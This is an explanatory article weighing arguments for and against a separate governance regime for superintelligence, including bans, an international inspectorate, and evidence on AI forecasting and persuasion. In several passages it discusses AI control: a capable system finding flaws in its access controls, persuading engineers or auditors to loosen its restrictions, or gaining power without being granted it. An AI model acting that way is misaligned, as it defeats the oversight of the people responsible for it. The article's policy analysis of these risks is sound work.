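# Does superintelligence need its own governance? The skeptical case and the replies

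## What a separate regime for superintelligence would be

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive domains. Several leading AI companies say their goal is to build it. Since 2023, first one of those companies and then campaigners and legislators have argued that it needs its own rules, such as an international inspectorate or an outright ban. Skeptics doubt that superintelligence makes sense as a separate legal category. They would rather have existing regulators govern AI, much as they govern cars and medical devices, and otherwise focus on making society more resilient to harm.

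### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work about as well as a competent human, though definitions vary. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists and prominent skeptics, mention a much stricter definition in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, under which a single system must be able to perform every economically valuable task. Superintelligence is supposed to be more capable than AGI, but people disagree about how much more capable and whether any threshold separates the two.

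In September 2026 President Trump told his administration to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. In US federal documents written after that date, "super intelligence" may therefore mean only AI.

Ordinary AI regulation works through existing law and regulators: sector rules, liability, and duties on developers to disclose information or submit to audits. For example, a company needs a licence to run self-driving cars, however intelligent their software is. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that Cruise fell behind its rival Waymo largely because it lost its licence.

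A separate regime consists of rules or institutions that apply only to superintelligence or its development. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026, would create one. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would prohibit any person or company from developing or deploying superintelligence. Individuals who tried would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". A new cabinet-level agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence built despite the ban.

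Only part of the bill is strictly a separate regime for superintelligence, though. The bill would also pause the development of other advanced AI until the new agency had written safety rules, and would then require developers to get federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). These provisions would cover systems well short of superintelligence. The same report said the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

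### Three proposals

Developers of the technology were among the early proponents of a special regime. In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who then led OpenAI, published *Governance of superintelligence*. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They used "superintelligence" to mean future systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI".

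Their main institutional idea was a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes. An international authority would oversee any project above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, limit how widely systems were deployed, and set security requirements. Tracking computing power and energy use would help identify projects near the threshold. Altman and his co-authors expected the scheme to develop in stages, with companies adopting parts of it voluntarily and individual countries following. They also wanted the leading developers to coordinate, either inside a joint project set up by major governments or under an agreed limit on how much frontier capability could grow each year.

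They wanted companies and open-source projects to be free to build models below the threshold without licences or audits, and they wanted individual countries, rather than the authority, to decide questions such as what an AI may say. The exemption for weaker models was as much a part of the proposal as the inspectorate, and it suited their own company, whose products at the time fell below the threshold. They gave no figure for that threshold. They also rejected a halt, writing that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime and that even this might not work.

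The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, took the opposite view on halting development. In 2023 it called for a six-month pause in advanced AI research. The request had no impact on the industry's pace, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. In October 2025 the institute launched the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), gives the wording and the first signatories, who include the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Barack Obama's national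 security adviser Susan Rice, and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. The number of signatories later passed 133,000, according to *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026).

Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed the statement, said that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. That description seems generous, because a prohibition that lasts until scientists agree and the public consents is a ban until then. The sentence also doesn't specify who would judge whether those conditions have been met.

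The institute released an American poll alongside the statement. In the poll, 64% said developers should not build superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, cited the 5% figure to claim that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. This doesn't follow, since a person can dislike unregulated development and still want their country to get there first. The 64% figure is the one relevant to the proposal, though it comes from a campaign's own poll.

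Andrea Miotti, founder of the non-profit ControlAI, supplied much of the detail that the one-sentence statement lacks. In a 2026 essay in Persuasion, he proposed that the United States prohibit superintelligence at home and then build an international agreement on the principle of "trust but verify". Each member would prevent anyone from developing superintelligence on its territory. Members could use export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation against outsiders who tried to develop it.

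Miotti thinks members could verify compliance because advanced AI depends on an industrial process that is hard to hide. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines TSMC needs, and most leading designs come from Nvidia. Large data centres use as much power as small cities and are visible in satellite images; the Federation of American Scientists used freely available images to map the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates. Miotti expects verification to get harder as algorithms improve and chips become more efficient. Within a few years, building superintelligence could take too few resources to monitor, which is why he wants to act now.

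He cites nuclear weapons as a precedent, since nobody has detonated one in conflict since 1945. The comparison is weaker than it looks because it shows states not using a weapon, whereas his treaty would have to stop them from building one. India, Pakistan and North Korea all tested nuclear weapons after the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force.

OpenAI would have allowed superintelligence under inspection, the signatories of the Statement would forbid it until two conditions hold, and Miotti would forbid it with no stated condition for lifting the ban. All of them assume that supervising superintelligence would differ in kind from supervising a bank or a drug company. Rost argues for this on theoretical grounds, saying that theories of government assume the governing and the governed have roughly comparable cognitive ability. A legislature can hand power to a central bank because it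 can monitor the bank, judge its record and take the power back. Rost applied six tests of good governance to an imagined superintelligent AI with limited public authority and found structural failures on four. Checks that normally work independently failed together because each relied on the same human capacity for oversight.

Rost writes about AI that governs people, so his result applies only partly to governments that regulate AI. But inspectors also have to understand the AI they inspect. If the gap in ability were as wide as Rost supposes, an ordinary inspector would be no better able to understand it than his legislature.

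### The calls for a ban in November 2026

On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on X that superintelligence "is arriving" and that what people do in the next year will have great consequences. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) linked his warning to a claim made two days before it by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. Alpöge had said that he and the company's model Claude had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, often called the hardest open problem in mathematics. The first reports described the proof as unchecked. The Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* cites a Scientific American report that the proof has since passed several computer-based checks and that independent mathematicians consider it almost certainly valid.

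Wang found it hard to imagine humans keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that keeps building better versions of itself. He also called it lazy thinking for his own industry to assume that superintelligence is inevitable and that only safety is left to work out. But he did not call for a ban in his post. In a follow-up quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he pointed to voluntary steps: Meta's delay of its Muse model, an accord among the companies, and Mark Zuckerberg's appeal to all labs to use most of their computing power for customers instead of self-improvement.

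Common Dreams collected responses from others who asked for more. Representative Yassamin Ansari wanted Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence without waiting for 2027. Sanders repeated both demands and called for a moratorium on data centres. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, complained that Wang had offered no solution, and proposed an immediate stop to training new frontier models, followed by a deal with China. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein dissented, denying that superintelligence is coming at all, and said the danger comes from the people who control the software.

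These demands differ more than they appear to in headlines. A ban on superintelligence would leave weaker models on the market and let companies keep improving them up to some limit. Fithian's stop would end work on every new frontier model, however capable, so it wouldn't require a definition of superintelligence.

Skeptics and believers disagree about how long the obstacles Wang identifies will hold AI back. He wrote that the gaps remaining before AI greatly surpasses people in every field are no longer gaps in intelligence but "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation", by which he meant that little is left to do. Narayanan and Kapoor name some of the same obstacles, such as knowledge that organisations have never written down and experiments that society will not allow anyone to rush, and conclude that the effects of AI will take decades to arrive. A proof in pure mathematics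 can't settle this disagreement, because mathematicians don't need factories or clinical trials to do their work.

### The skeptical case in four premises

Narayanan and Kapoor present their essay as a worldview and not as the defence of a single proposition, so a reader has to assemble the argument against a separate regime from its parts. It comes to four premises:

1. No coherent line marks superintelligence off from other advanced AI.
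2. Change will be gradual, because the physical world and human institutions limit its speed.
3. Ordinary regulation can adapt in time.
4. A special regime now would cost more than it saves.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities are likely to go on increasing indefinitely, so their argument does not depend on a prediction that AI will stall. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when the Statement came out, is a skeptic who does expect a stall, because he regards large language models as a technological dead end.

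If no line marks where superintelligence begins, a law against "superintelligence" has no definite object, however fast AI improves. But a law could be written in other terms. Narayanan and Kapoor drop the word superintelligence and restate the worry about losing control of AI in terms of power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment. Legislators could do the same, or they could use a threshold of computing power like OpenAI's, which requires no theory of intelligence. The lack of a line is therefore a reason against vague rules, but it doesn't settle whether strict rules with a better definition would be wise.

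The claim that change will be gradual is empirical, and it too can be true or false regardless of the other claims. It has two parts: that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists, and that "speed limits" hold back AI progress itself. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from forecasters at the AI Futures Project, disputes each part separately. Narayanan and Kapoor rely mainly on slow spread. They say their argument applies even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast, because they think benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy AI.

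That is a large assumption, because a system could do serious damage from inside a laboratory before any firm had reorganised around it, and so could a criminal with a capable model. These skeptics concede the second case, writing in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) that an attacker need not go through the slow process of organisational adoption. Their position on misuse rests instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given capability, and on resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm.

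Slow change also doesn't justify any particular policy by itself. Twenty slow years help only if governments use them, so concluding from gradual change that no special regime is needed assumes that ordinary regulation can adapt. That assumption in turn depends on gradual change, because the speed of the technology determines how quickly regulation must adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor cite historical cases, including steamboats, meatpacking and aviation, in which regulation ended races where companies had cut corners on safety, but these cases don't show that regulation can do the same for a technology that helps to develop its own successor. In their May 2026 essay, they also admit that the United States is bad at normal policymaking and that the federal government hasn't acted even on measures that both camps support.

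The premise that drastic measures do harm has two versions, and only one depends on whether AI is normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor say that drastic measures would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal technology, so this version depends on the arguments above. Somebody who expects uncontrollable superintelligence in three years will accept a lot of market concentration to prevent it. Their other argument doesn't depend on timing. They say that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium, that its core techniques are well known, and that rival states can match frontier capabilities within months. If they are right, a prohibition would gain only a few months and do increasing harm, even if superintelligence is real and near. Miotti's account of the chip supply chain is a direct reply to this argument, and the disagreement about chips doesn't depend on the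 nature of intelligence.

Taken literally, "would cost more than it saves" is also a stronger claim than Narayanan and Kapoor can make. They reject cost-benefit calculation for AI catastrophes because they see neither a useful set of past cases nor a precise model from which to derive the probabilities. Instead, they prefer policies that do no harm if the assumptions behind them are wrong, and they appeal to the liberal principle that the state should not restrict freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. These are serious considerations, but they place the burden of proof on the regulator without showing whether a separate regime would do more harm than good.

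### What the skeptics would regulate

Narayanan and Kapoor do support regulating AI. Where people begin to use it in newly consequential ways, they write, "we can and must regulate" it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they favour transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, mandatory reporting of adverse events and protection for whistleblowers, and they count auditing among the main ways to keep AI under control. In a Jotwell review, a legal scholar likewise writes that their argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and misinformation.

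They argue against what they call extraordinary intervention. They consider a measure more extraordinary if it restricts activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government. By that standard, they class export controls on chips as modest. They also think that voluntary evaluations before release could, if done well, give defenders time to prepare. They object to licences for releasing models and to restrictions on open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download). A treaty ban would be more extraordinary still.

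*Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor 2025), written jointly with proponents of a scenario in which AI advances very fast, reports substantial agreement between the two camps on near-term policy priorities. Narayanan and Kapoor also advise governments to be cautious about pursuing measures that would make a superintelligence harder to control, such as promoting open models, and to be readier to change course if the trajectory of AI changes.

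## Is there a line between AGI and superintelligence?

Rules that apply only to superintelligence need a way to distinguish it from other AI, and the skeptics' first premise is that no coherent way exists. Their argument is mostly conceptual, but it relies on two predictions about what AI won't be able to do. By late 2026, researchers had run tests that came close to checking both.

### Why skeptics think the concept is incoherent

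In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor criticize a familiar diagram that places animals, people and future machines along a single line of intelligence. They say that intelligence isn't well defined, especially as a comparison between species, and that nobody can measure it on one scale. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Walsh had already listed measurement as a weak point of the intelligence explosion idea in 2016, and had also asked why the human level should be special.

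In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), all members of a Google research team, doubt that there is a clear human level of intelligence. They argue that intelligence has many dimensions and arises more between minds than inside them. One of their examples is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounts did for the economy. The accounting system, they write, was functionally more intelligent than he was. They think a single AI model fits the same pattern, because reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 solve hard problems better by simulating a debate among several points of view. If human intelligence already belongs to groups, "smarter than a human" could mean smarter than one person alone or smarter than a civilisation, which are very different standards.

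Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, argued in a 2025 paper that AGI is an incoherent construct. If he is right, there is no coherent line between AGI and superintelligence, and a definition that measures superintelligence against AGI, as OpenAI's does, is incoherent too. His objection wouldn't apply to a definition that compares AI with the best human experts, because it doesn't mention AGI.

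Superintelligence can also be defined without a single scale. One hospital can be better than another at every treatment even if nobody agrees on how to weigh heart surgery against childbirth. The usual definition of superintelligence can be written in the same way, so that a system is superintelligent if it beats the best human by at least a margin *m* in at least a share *s* of the domains on some list. Somebody has to choose the list, the margin and the share, and reasonable people will choose differently. The definition depends on those choices, but the lack of a single scale doesn't make it meaningless.

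Narayanan and Kapoor then set intelligence aside and distinguish capability, which is roughly what a system can do, from power over its environment. In these terms, the fear of superintelligence is that growing capability will give AI growing power, and that enough power will lead to a loss of control. Those who fear superintelligence tend to doubt that anyone can keep a very capable system from gaining power, so they work on alignment, which means getting a powerful system to act in human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would intervene earlier by limiting the power that capable systems get, with tools such as audits, live monitoring, permissions that cover only what a task requires, and circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a preset limit.

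The distinction between capability and power is useful, because a brilliant system that nobody listens to and that has no network connection is less dangerous than a stupid one that controls a power grid. But capability can lead to power, because a system could find a flaw in its access controls or talk somebody into relaxing them, and a more capable system would presumably be better at both. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge the role of persuasion when they write that control is much more tractable if AI isn't meaningfully more capable than people with AI assistance, "especially if superhuman persuasion turns out to be an unfounded concern".

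They next argue that human power comes from knowledge and tools. Modern humans hardly differ in biology from their pre-technological ancestors, yet modern humans can change the planet's climate. In that sense, they say, modern people are already "superintelligent" compared with those ancestors. But this comparison holds biology fixed, so it can't show that biology is unimportant. Chimpanzees with a library and a machine shop would not industrialise. Tools multiply the ability to invent and use them, and AI agents can use tools too.

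From this Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that there is no useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with the help of AI. The trouble is that this is close to true by construction. A person who has an AI can always copy its answer, so as long as the person never overrides it wrongly:

performance (person + AI) ≥ performance (AI)

The inequality holds for a pocket calculator, and it would hold for a machine that surpassed every scientist alive, so it can't distinguish the two. A more informative quantity is what the person adds:

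contribution = performance (person + AI) − performance (AI)

If the person in a human-AI pair contributes a lot, people are still doing something that the machine can't. If the person contributes nothing, the pair does no better than the AI alone, and if the contribution is negative, the pair does worse. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in chess the human "can hardly do better than simply deferring to AI", but they predict that relatively few real-world cognitive tasks will be like chess. The conceptual argument is weak without this prediction, which is an empirical claim.

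### What the other side means by superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described three forms of superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, only much faster. He wrote that a mind running at ten thousand times human speed could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many general domains. Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, somewhat as humans are smarter than other animals. Only the quality form relies on anything like the diagram that Narayanan and Kapoor attack. The other two need only more of the abilities humans already have, so someone could reject the ranking of species and still think both are possible.

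*Levels of AGI* (2023), by a Google DeepMind team led by Meredith Ringel Morris, sorts systems by generality, either narrow or general, and by performance. A "competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everybody. The paper calls a general system at the superhuman level artificial superintelligence. On this scale, AGI covers a range of levels, and superintelligence is the highest.

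The scheme makes the line much clearer, but percentiles can't distinguish between systems that outperform everyone. A system that narrowly beats the world's best chemist and one that makes all chemists redundant both outperform 100% of people, so the scheme doesn't show where "far exceeds" begins. *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space* (2023) sets an even lower bar, counting as superhuman any better approximation to some level of intelligence than humans provide. Ranking systems against skilled adults also leaves open whether those adults can use AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider the decisive question.

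Defenders of the concept can reply that a vague boundary still separates clear cases. No particular height turns a hill into a mountain, but Everest is clearly a mountain. Likewise, a spam filter isn't superintelligent, but a system that spent a year producing better work than every leading scientist, engineer and strategist would be. This answers the complaint that there is no sharp line, but it helps less with systems that are far ahead of people in some respects and level or behind in others, because hills and mountains differ mainly in height.

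### Four hard cases

A chess engine beats every human at chess and can do nothing else, so it is superhuman but narrow on the DeepMind grid. Nobody wants a treaty to govern it. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute its advantage over people to speed, and they say that limits on human speed don't matter in most areas because few tasks require fast reactions or long sequential calculations. If they are right about chess, a grandmaster with a year for every move should be able to match a modern engine, which seems doubtful. Even if that were true, people rarely have a year to make a real decision, so an advantage in speed alone can still be decisive.

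A large corporation outperforms any individual at most of what it does. For example, no single person could design and build an airliner. Evans and colleagues point out that companies and states already have their own legal standing and a collective agency that no member fully controls. Governments regulate companies with ordinary law, so corporations are a good example for the skeptics. Bostrom's definition excludes today's corporations, but only because it requires a collective superintelligence to outperform every existing cognitive system.

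However, a company is made of people, who sleep, quit, leak documents and testify in court. The state therefore has potential witnesses inside every firm, and a firm can't move much faster than its staff. OpenAI's leaders imagined an AI that matched a large corporation's output. Without human staff, such an AI would pose a new problem for regulators even if it were no more intelligent than the corporation.

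The next case is an AI that does research as well as a competent human scientist and no better, run as a thousand copies at fifty times human speed. Together the copies would do 50,000 researcher-years of work per calendar year, and each would finish a decade of work in less than two and a half months without becoming any smarter. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) separates a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion for this reason, and treats the first as possible without the second. A government would see ten years of research arrive between two budget votes, although the sped-up minds would experience progress at a normal pace.

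The 50,000 figure overstates what the copies would achieve, because some steps must follow others and copies of one mind share its blind spots. Evans and colleagues stress that effective groups depend on specialisation and structured disagreement, so a thousand copies might do much worse than a thousand different people. Still, the owner could turn AGI into something close to Bostrom's speed or collective superintelligence by renting more computers, which makes the line between the two hard to define. A test of the model alone would miss this change, because it comes from how the owner runs the model.

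The last case is an official who must approve an AI's decisions about interest rates and who does worse whenever she overrides it. She still holds the legal power, but her contribution is zero or negative. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this problem. Where a human must approve every action, they expect that person either to become a rubber stamp or to lose out to a less safe competitor. They would rather build narrow tools for the parts that need superhuman speed while people keep control of the whole system, as in a nuclear reactor. This works when people can judge the result. A player who copies an engine's moves can still see who won the game, but the official's decisions play out over years, alongside many other causes, and she may never learn whether deferring was wise. Control therefore depends heavily on whether people can check the work, and a system could produce work nobody can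 check long before it was superintelligent by anyone's definition.

### Can AI out-forecast trained humans?

The official's position will become more common if AI comes to far outperform humans in more fields, as it already does in chess. Narayanan and Kapoor think this won't happen in forecasting or persuasion. They believe that chance puts a limit, which they call irreducible error, on performance in both, and that humans are already close to it.

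Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams, and especially when those teams have "simple automated tools". The tools can't include the AI being tested, because the team could then copy its forecasts and the prediction could never fail. They admit they haven't settled how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration, where stated probabilities don't match how often events happen.

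On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hundreds of entrants on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, had answered questions that would resolve by September, including the price of Brent crude, the spread of a hantavirus outbreak and whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres. They scored more points the closer their forecasts were to the truth and the longer they stayed close. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AIs also came second and fifth, with humans third and fourth. The winning bot came from Jeffrey Liang, a Texan who estimates he spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

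The win doesn't meet the prediction as worded. Each cup has only about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, and many aren't geopolitical, though some are, such as who will win an election in Nepal. The human entrants competed as individuals and weren't necessarily the world's best. With hundreds of entrants and so few questions, luck greatly affects who comes first, and humans had taken the top two places in the previous cup. A forecaster who works with Preseen, one of the competing AI companies, wrote in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* that such tournaments are "more like exhibition results" than stringent head-to-head contests. He wrote this two weeks before the final result, when an AI was already in the lead.

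A better test is the FutureEval series, in which Metaculus pits a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots and hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the humans won. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots scored −20.03. In spring 2026, over 99 questions, they scored −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

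The summer result was closer still. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) put the bots at −0.26, which left the humans very slightly ahead, though the score is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. The series matches the prediction only partly, because its questions range well beyond geopolitics, but it does use the right human comparison, which is trained people forecasting as a team.

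The series also offers some evidence about collective intelligence. In spring, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the professionals and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, so pooling seemed to help a little. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. These were different bots of uneven quality, not copies of one good one, but the result is a reason not to assume that a thousand machines are a thousand times as useful as one.

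A third source of evidence is ForecastBench, which compares AI with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. One of them ranked above the superforecaster median on questions from prediction markets, which often call for judgement about one-off events. But the institute last collected superforecasts in 2024 and uses a statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer AI. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to relying on such an old baseline. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasts, but the objection is sound, and the institute lists the same caveat. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn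 2026.

The forecasting prediction has narrowly survived, since nobody has shown AI meaningfully beating a trained human team on geopolitical questions. The tests show parity, which we would expect to see at some point whether or not AI can go further. If humans are already near the limit of what anyone can foresee, AI should catch up and then stop; otherwise it should overtake them. The change from −1.25 to −0.26 is too small to favour either possibility, but a few more seasons ought to settle the question.

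Humans may also remain better than AI at kinds of forecasting that these contests don't cover. The cup's forecasts extend only four months ahead. And governments often want conditional forecasts, such as what would happen to crime if they cut police funding. The Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones, and the experts interviewed for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* thought it still lagged behind top superforecasters on them.

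By Narayanan and Kapoor's standard, AI that only matches human forecasters can still give an organisation more power over its environment, because it is faster and cheaper. According to the Hindustan Times article, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the startup FutureSearch needs ten minutes and a few dollars. An organisation could order a thousand expert-level forecasts in a morning.

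### Can AI talk people into acting against their interests?

The second prediction is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their self-interest. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest relevant experiments, with 18,978 text conversations involving 6,923 people. Several of the researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute, which funded the study.

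In the first three of the four studies, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted for a median of 14 minutes with an AI or a human trying to persuade them, without being told which it was, and rated the proposal again. The human persuaders ranged from random online workers to 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, had paid time to research them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table gives the AI's lead over each group in percentage points of agreement.

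| Human persuaders | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|
| Random online workers | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 |

In the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coaching didn't significantly improve their results. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each persuader's effect, and none of the 318 estimates exceeded the AI's average effect.

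The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers held it to roughly human length and speed. Debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took around 95 seconds, while the unconstrained AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. The AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation without the limits and about 12 with them. Across all the groups, the number of claims correlated closely with how far people's views moved. The number of accurate claims correlated less closely, and participants were largely unable to tell when a persuader's claims were false.

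In the fourth study, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with an AI or with a canvasser from a firm that had spent seven years raising funds for that charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. Neither effect was detectable about four and a half months later. The AI's effect on political attitudes also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, though the human persuaders' effect had disappeared by then.

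These experiments easily meet the "trained humans" part of the prediction but not the self-interest part, because people give up nothing by changing their view of a policy, and they often give to charity because they want to. Narayanan and Kapoor had raised this objection in advance, when they dismissed an earlier evaluation in which people could forfeit £20 to charity. The bonus here was a twentieth of that. So the result can't count against their prediction as they worded it, and they didn't invent the wording afterwards to escape the result.

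It does count against the reasoning behind the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor gave persuasion as an example of a task in which human performance is already close to the limit, but in these conversations the AI moved people by about 14 points compared with a neutral chat, while the best human group moved them by fewer than 10. They had also said that speed is irrelevant in most areas, but here it accounted for all of the AI's measurable lead over the coached debaters, in ordinary conversation rather than a task like running a reactor.

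They could still answer that the comparison was unfair. The researchers disabled copying and pasting, so the humans couldn't use AI while they argued. A debater with AI could presumably have matched the machine by pasting in whatever it wrote. But that debater would be deferring to the machine, like the official with her interest rates, and the tie wouldn't reassure anyone worried about who is in control.

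The prediction will be hard to test directly, because an ethics board is unlikely to let researchers study whether an AI can persuade people to hand over their savings. Evidence is more likely to come from fraud cases, which don't have control groups. For AI control, the relevant targets would be engineers and auditors with the authority to loosen an AI's restrictions, who might talk to it every day for months. A single chat with an online volunteer is weak evidence of how well they would resist persuasion.

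### What a vague line means for policy

Evans and colleagues think that imagining superintelligence as a single giant mind leads to policies against "a technology that may never exist". They want institutions in which AI systems and people check one another. For instance, a labour department might use its own AI to audit a company's hiring algorithm. Their proposal would still require governments to do a lot, and it would apply to systems that exist today.

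The vagueness matters most for criminal laws. If trying to build superintelligence can lead to prison, as it could under the Sanders and Casar bill, researchers should be able to tell in advance whether their project is a crime. That could be difficult, as the example of the thousand copies shows, because the same model might be legal on one set of computers and illegal on a larger one. A rough line is more tolerable for a duty to report a project or admit an inspector, because a mistake means some extra paperwork for the developer.

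The hard cases suggest that a rule could instead refer to something other than intelligence. A limit on computing power in use would cover the thousand copies, which a test of a single copy would miss. For the official's case, a rule could limit which decisions an institution may hand to a system whose work nobody can check. Neither rule would apply to a chess engine.

Narayanan and Kapoor's focus on power supports rules of this kind, including some severe ones. If the danger comes from the power AI systems hold, a legislature could forbid giving any AI, however intelligent, control of things such as a power grid or large payments without human approval. Their essay leaves out military AI, where decisions about what power to hand over have the highest stakes. A rule about permissions also shares the weakness of their whole approach. It restrains the people who grant power to AI but does little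 about a system that can obtain power without being given it.

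## Limits set by the physical world and by adoption

The skeptics' second premise is that AI will change the world gradually, over decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most of the delay to come after researchers develop AI methods, as people turn those methods into products and then rearrange their work around the products.

### From invention to diffusion

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor separate invention, which produces new methods such as large language models, from innovation, which turns those methods into products. Diffusion is the spread of those products as people and firms adopt them. In a World Bank talk on the essay, Narayanan used programming as an example. The language model is the invention, and an AI code editor is a product built on it. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps, and a society that had fully adapted might have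 software with "extreme personalization".

Their main historical example is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David studied. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity had barely affected productivity statistics. Factory owners who switched to electric power gained little efficiency until they redesigned whole factories around production lines. They also had to give workers more autonomy and change how they hired and trained them, and they could only learn what worked by experimenting.

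AI doesn't need new power stations or wiring in every building, and a company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor accept this but think it has made diffusion only slightly faster, because changing habits, organisations and laws takes much longer than getting access. They point out that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

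Much of what an organisation knows is also tacit, meaning that nobody has written it down. A purchasing manager may know which suppliers deliver on time, and an AI trained on the company's documents won't learn this. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect that developers will have to repeat much of the learning in each sector and, for complex tasks, in each organisation. Privacy rules and commercial secrecy limit how much one organisation can learn from another.

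Adoption is slower still where errors can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 cases in which machine learning was used to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most used statistical techniques that were decades old. One reason is that complex models can fail in ways their developers don't notice. The health software company Epic built a sepsis prediction tool that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing the tool partly relied on the diagnosis it was supposed to predict.

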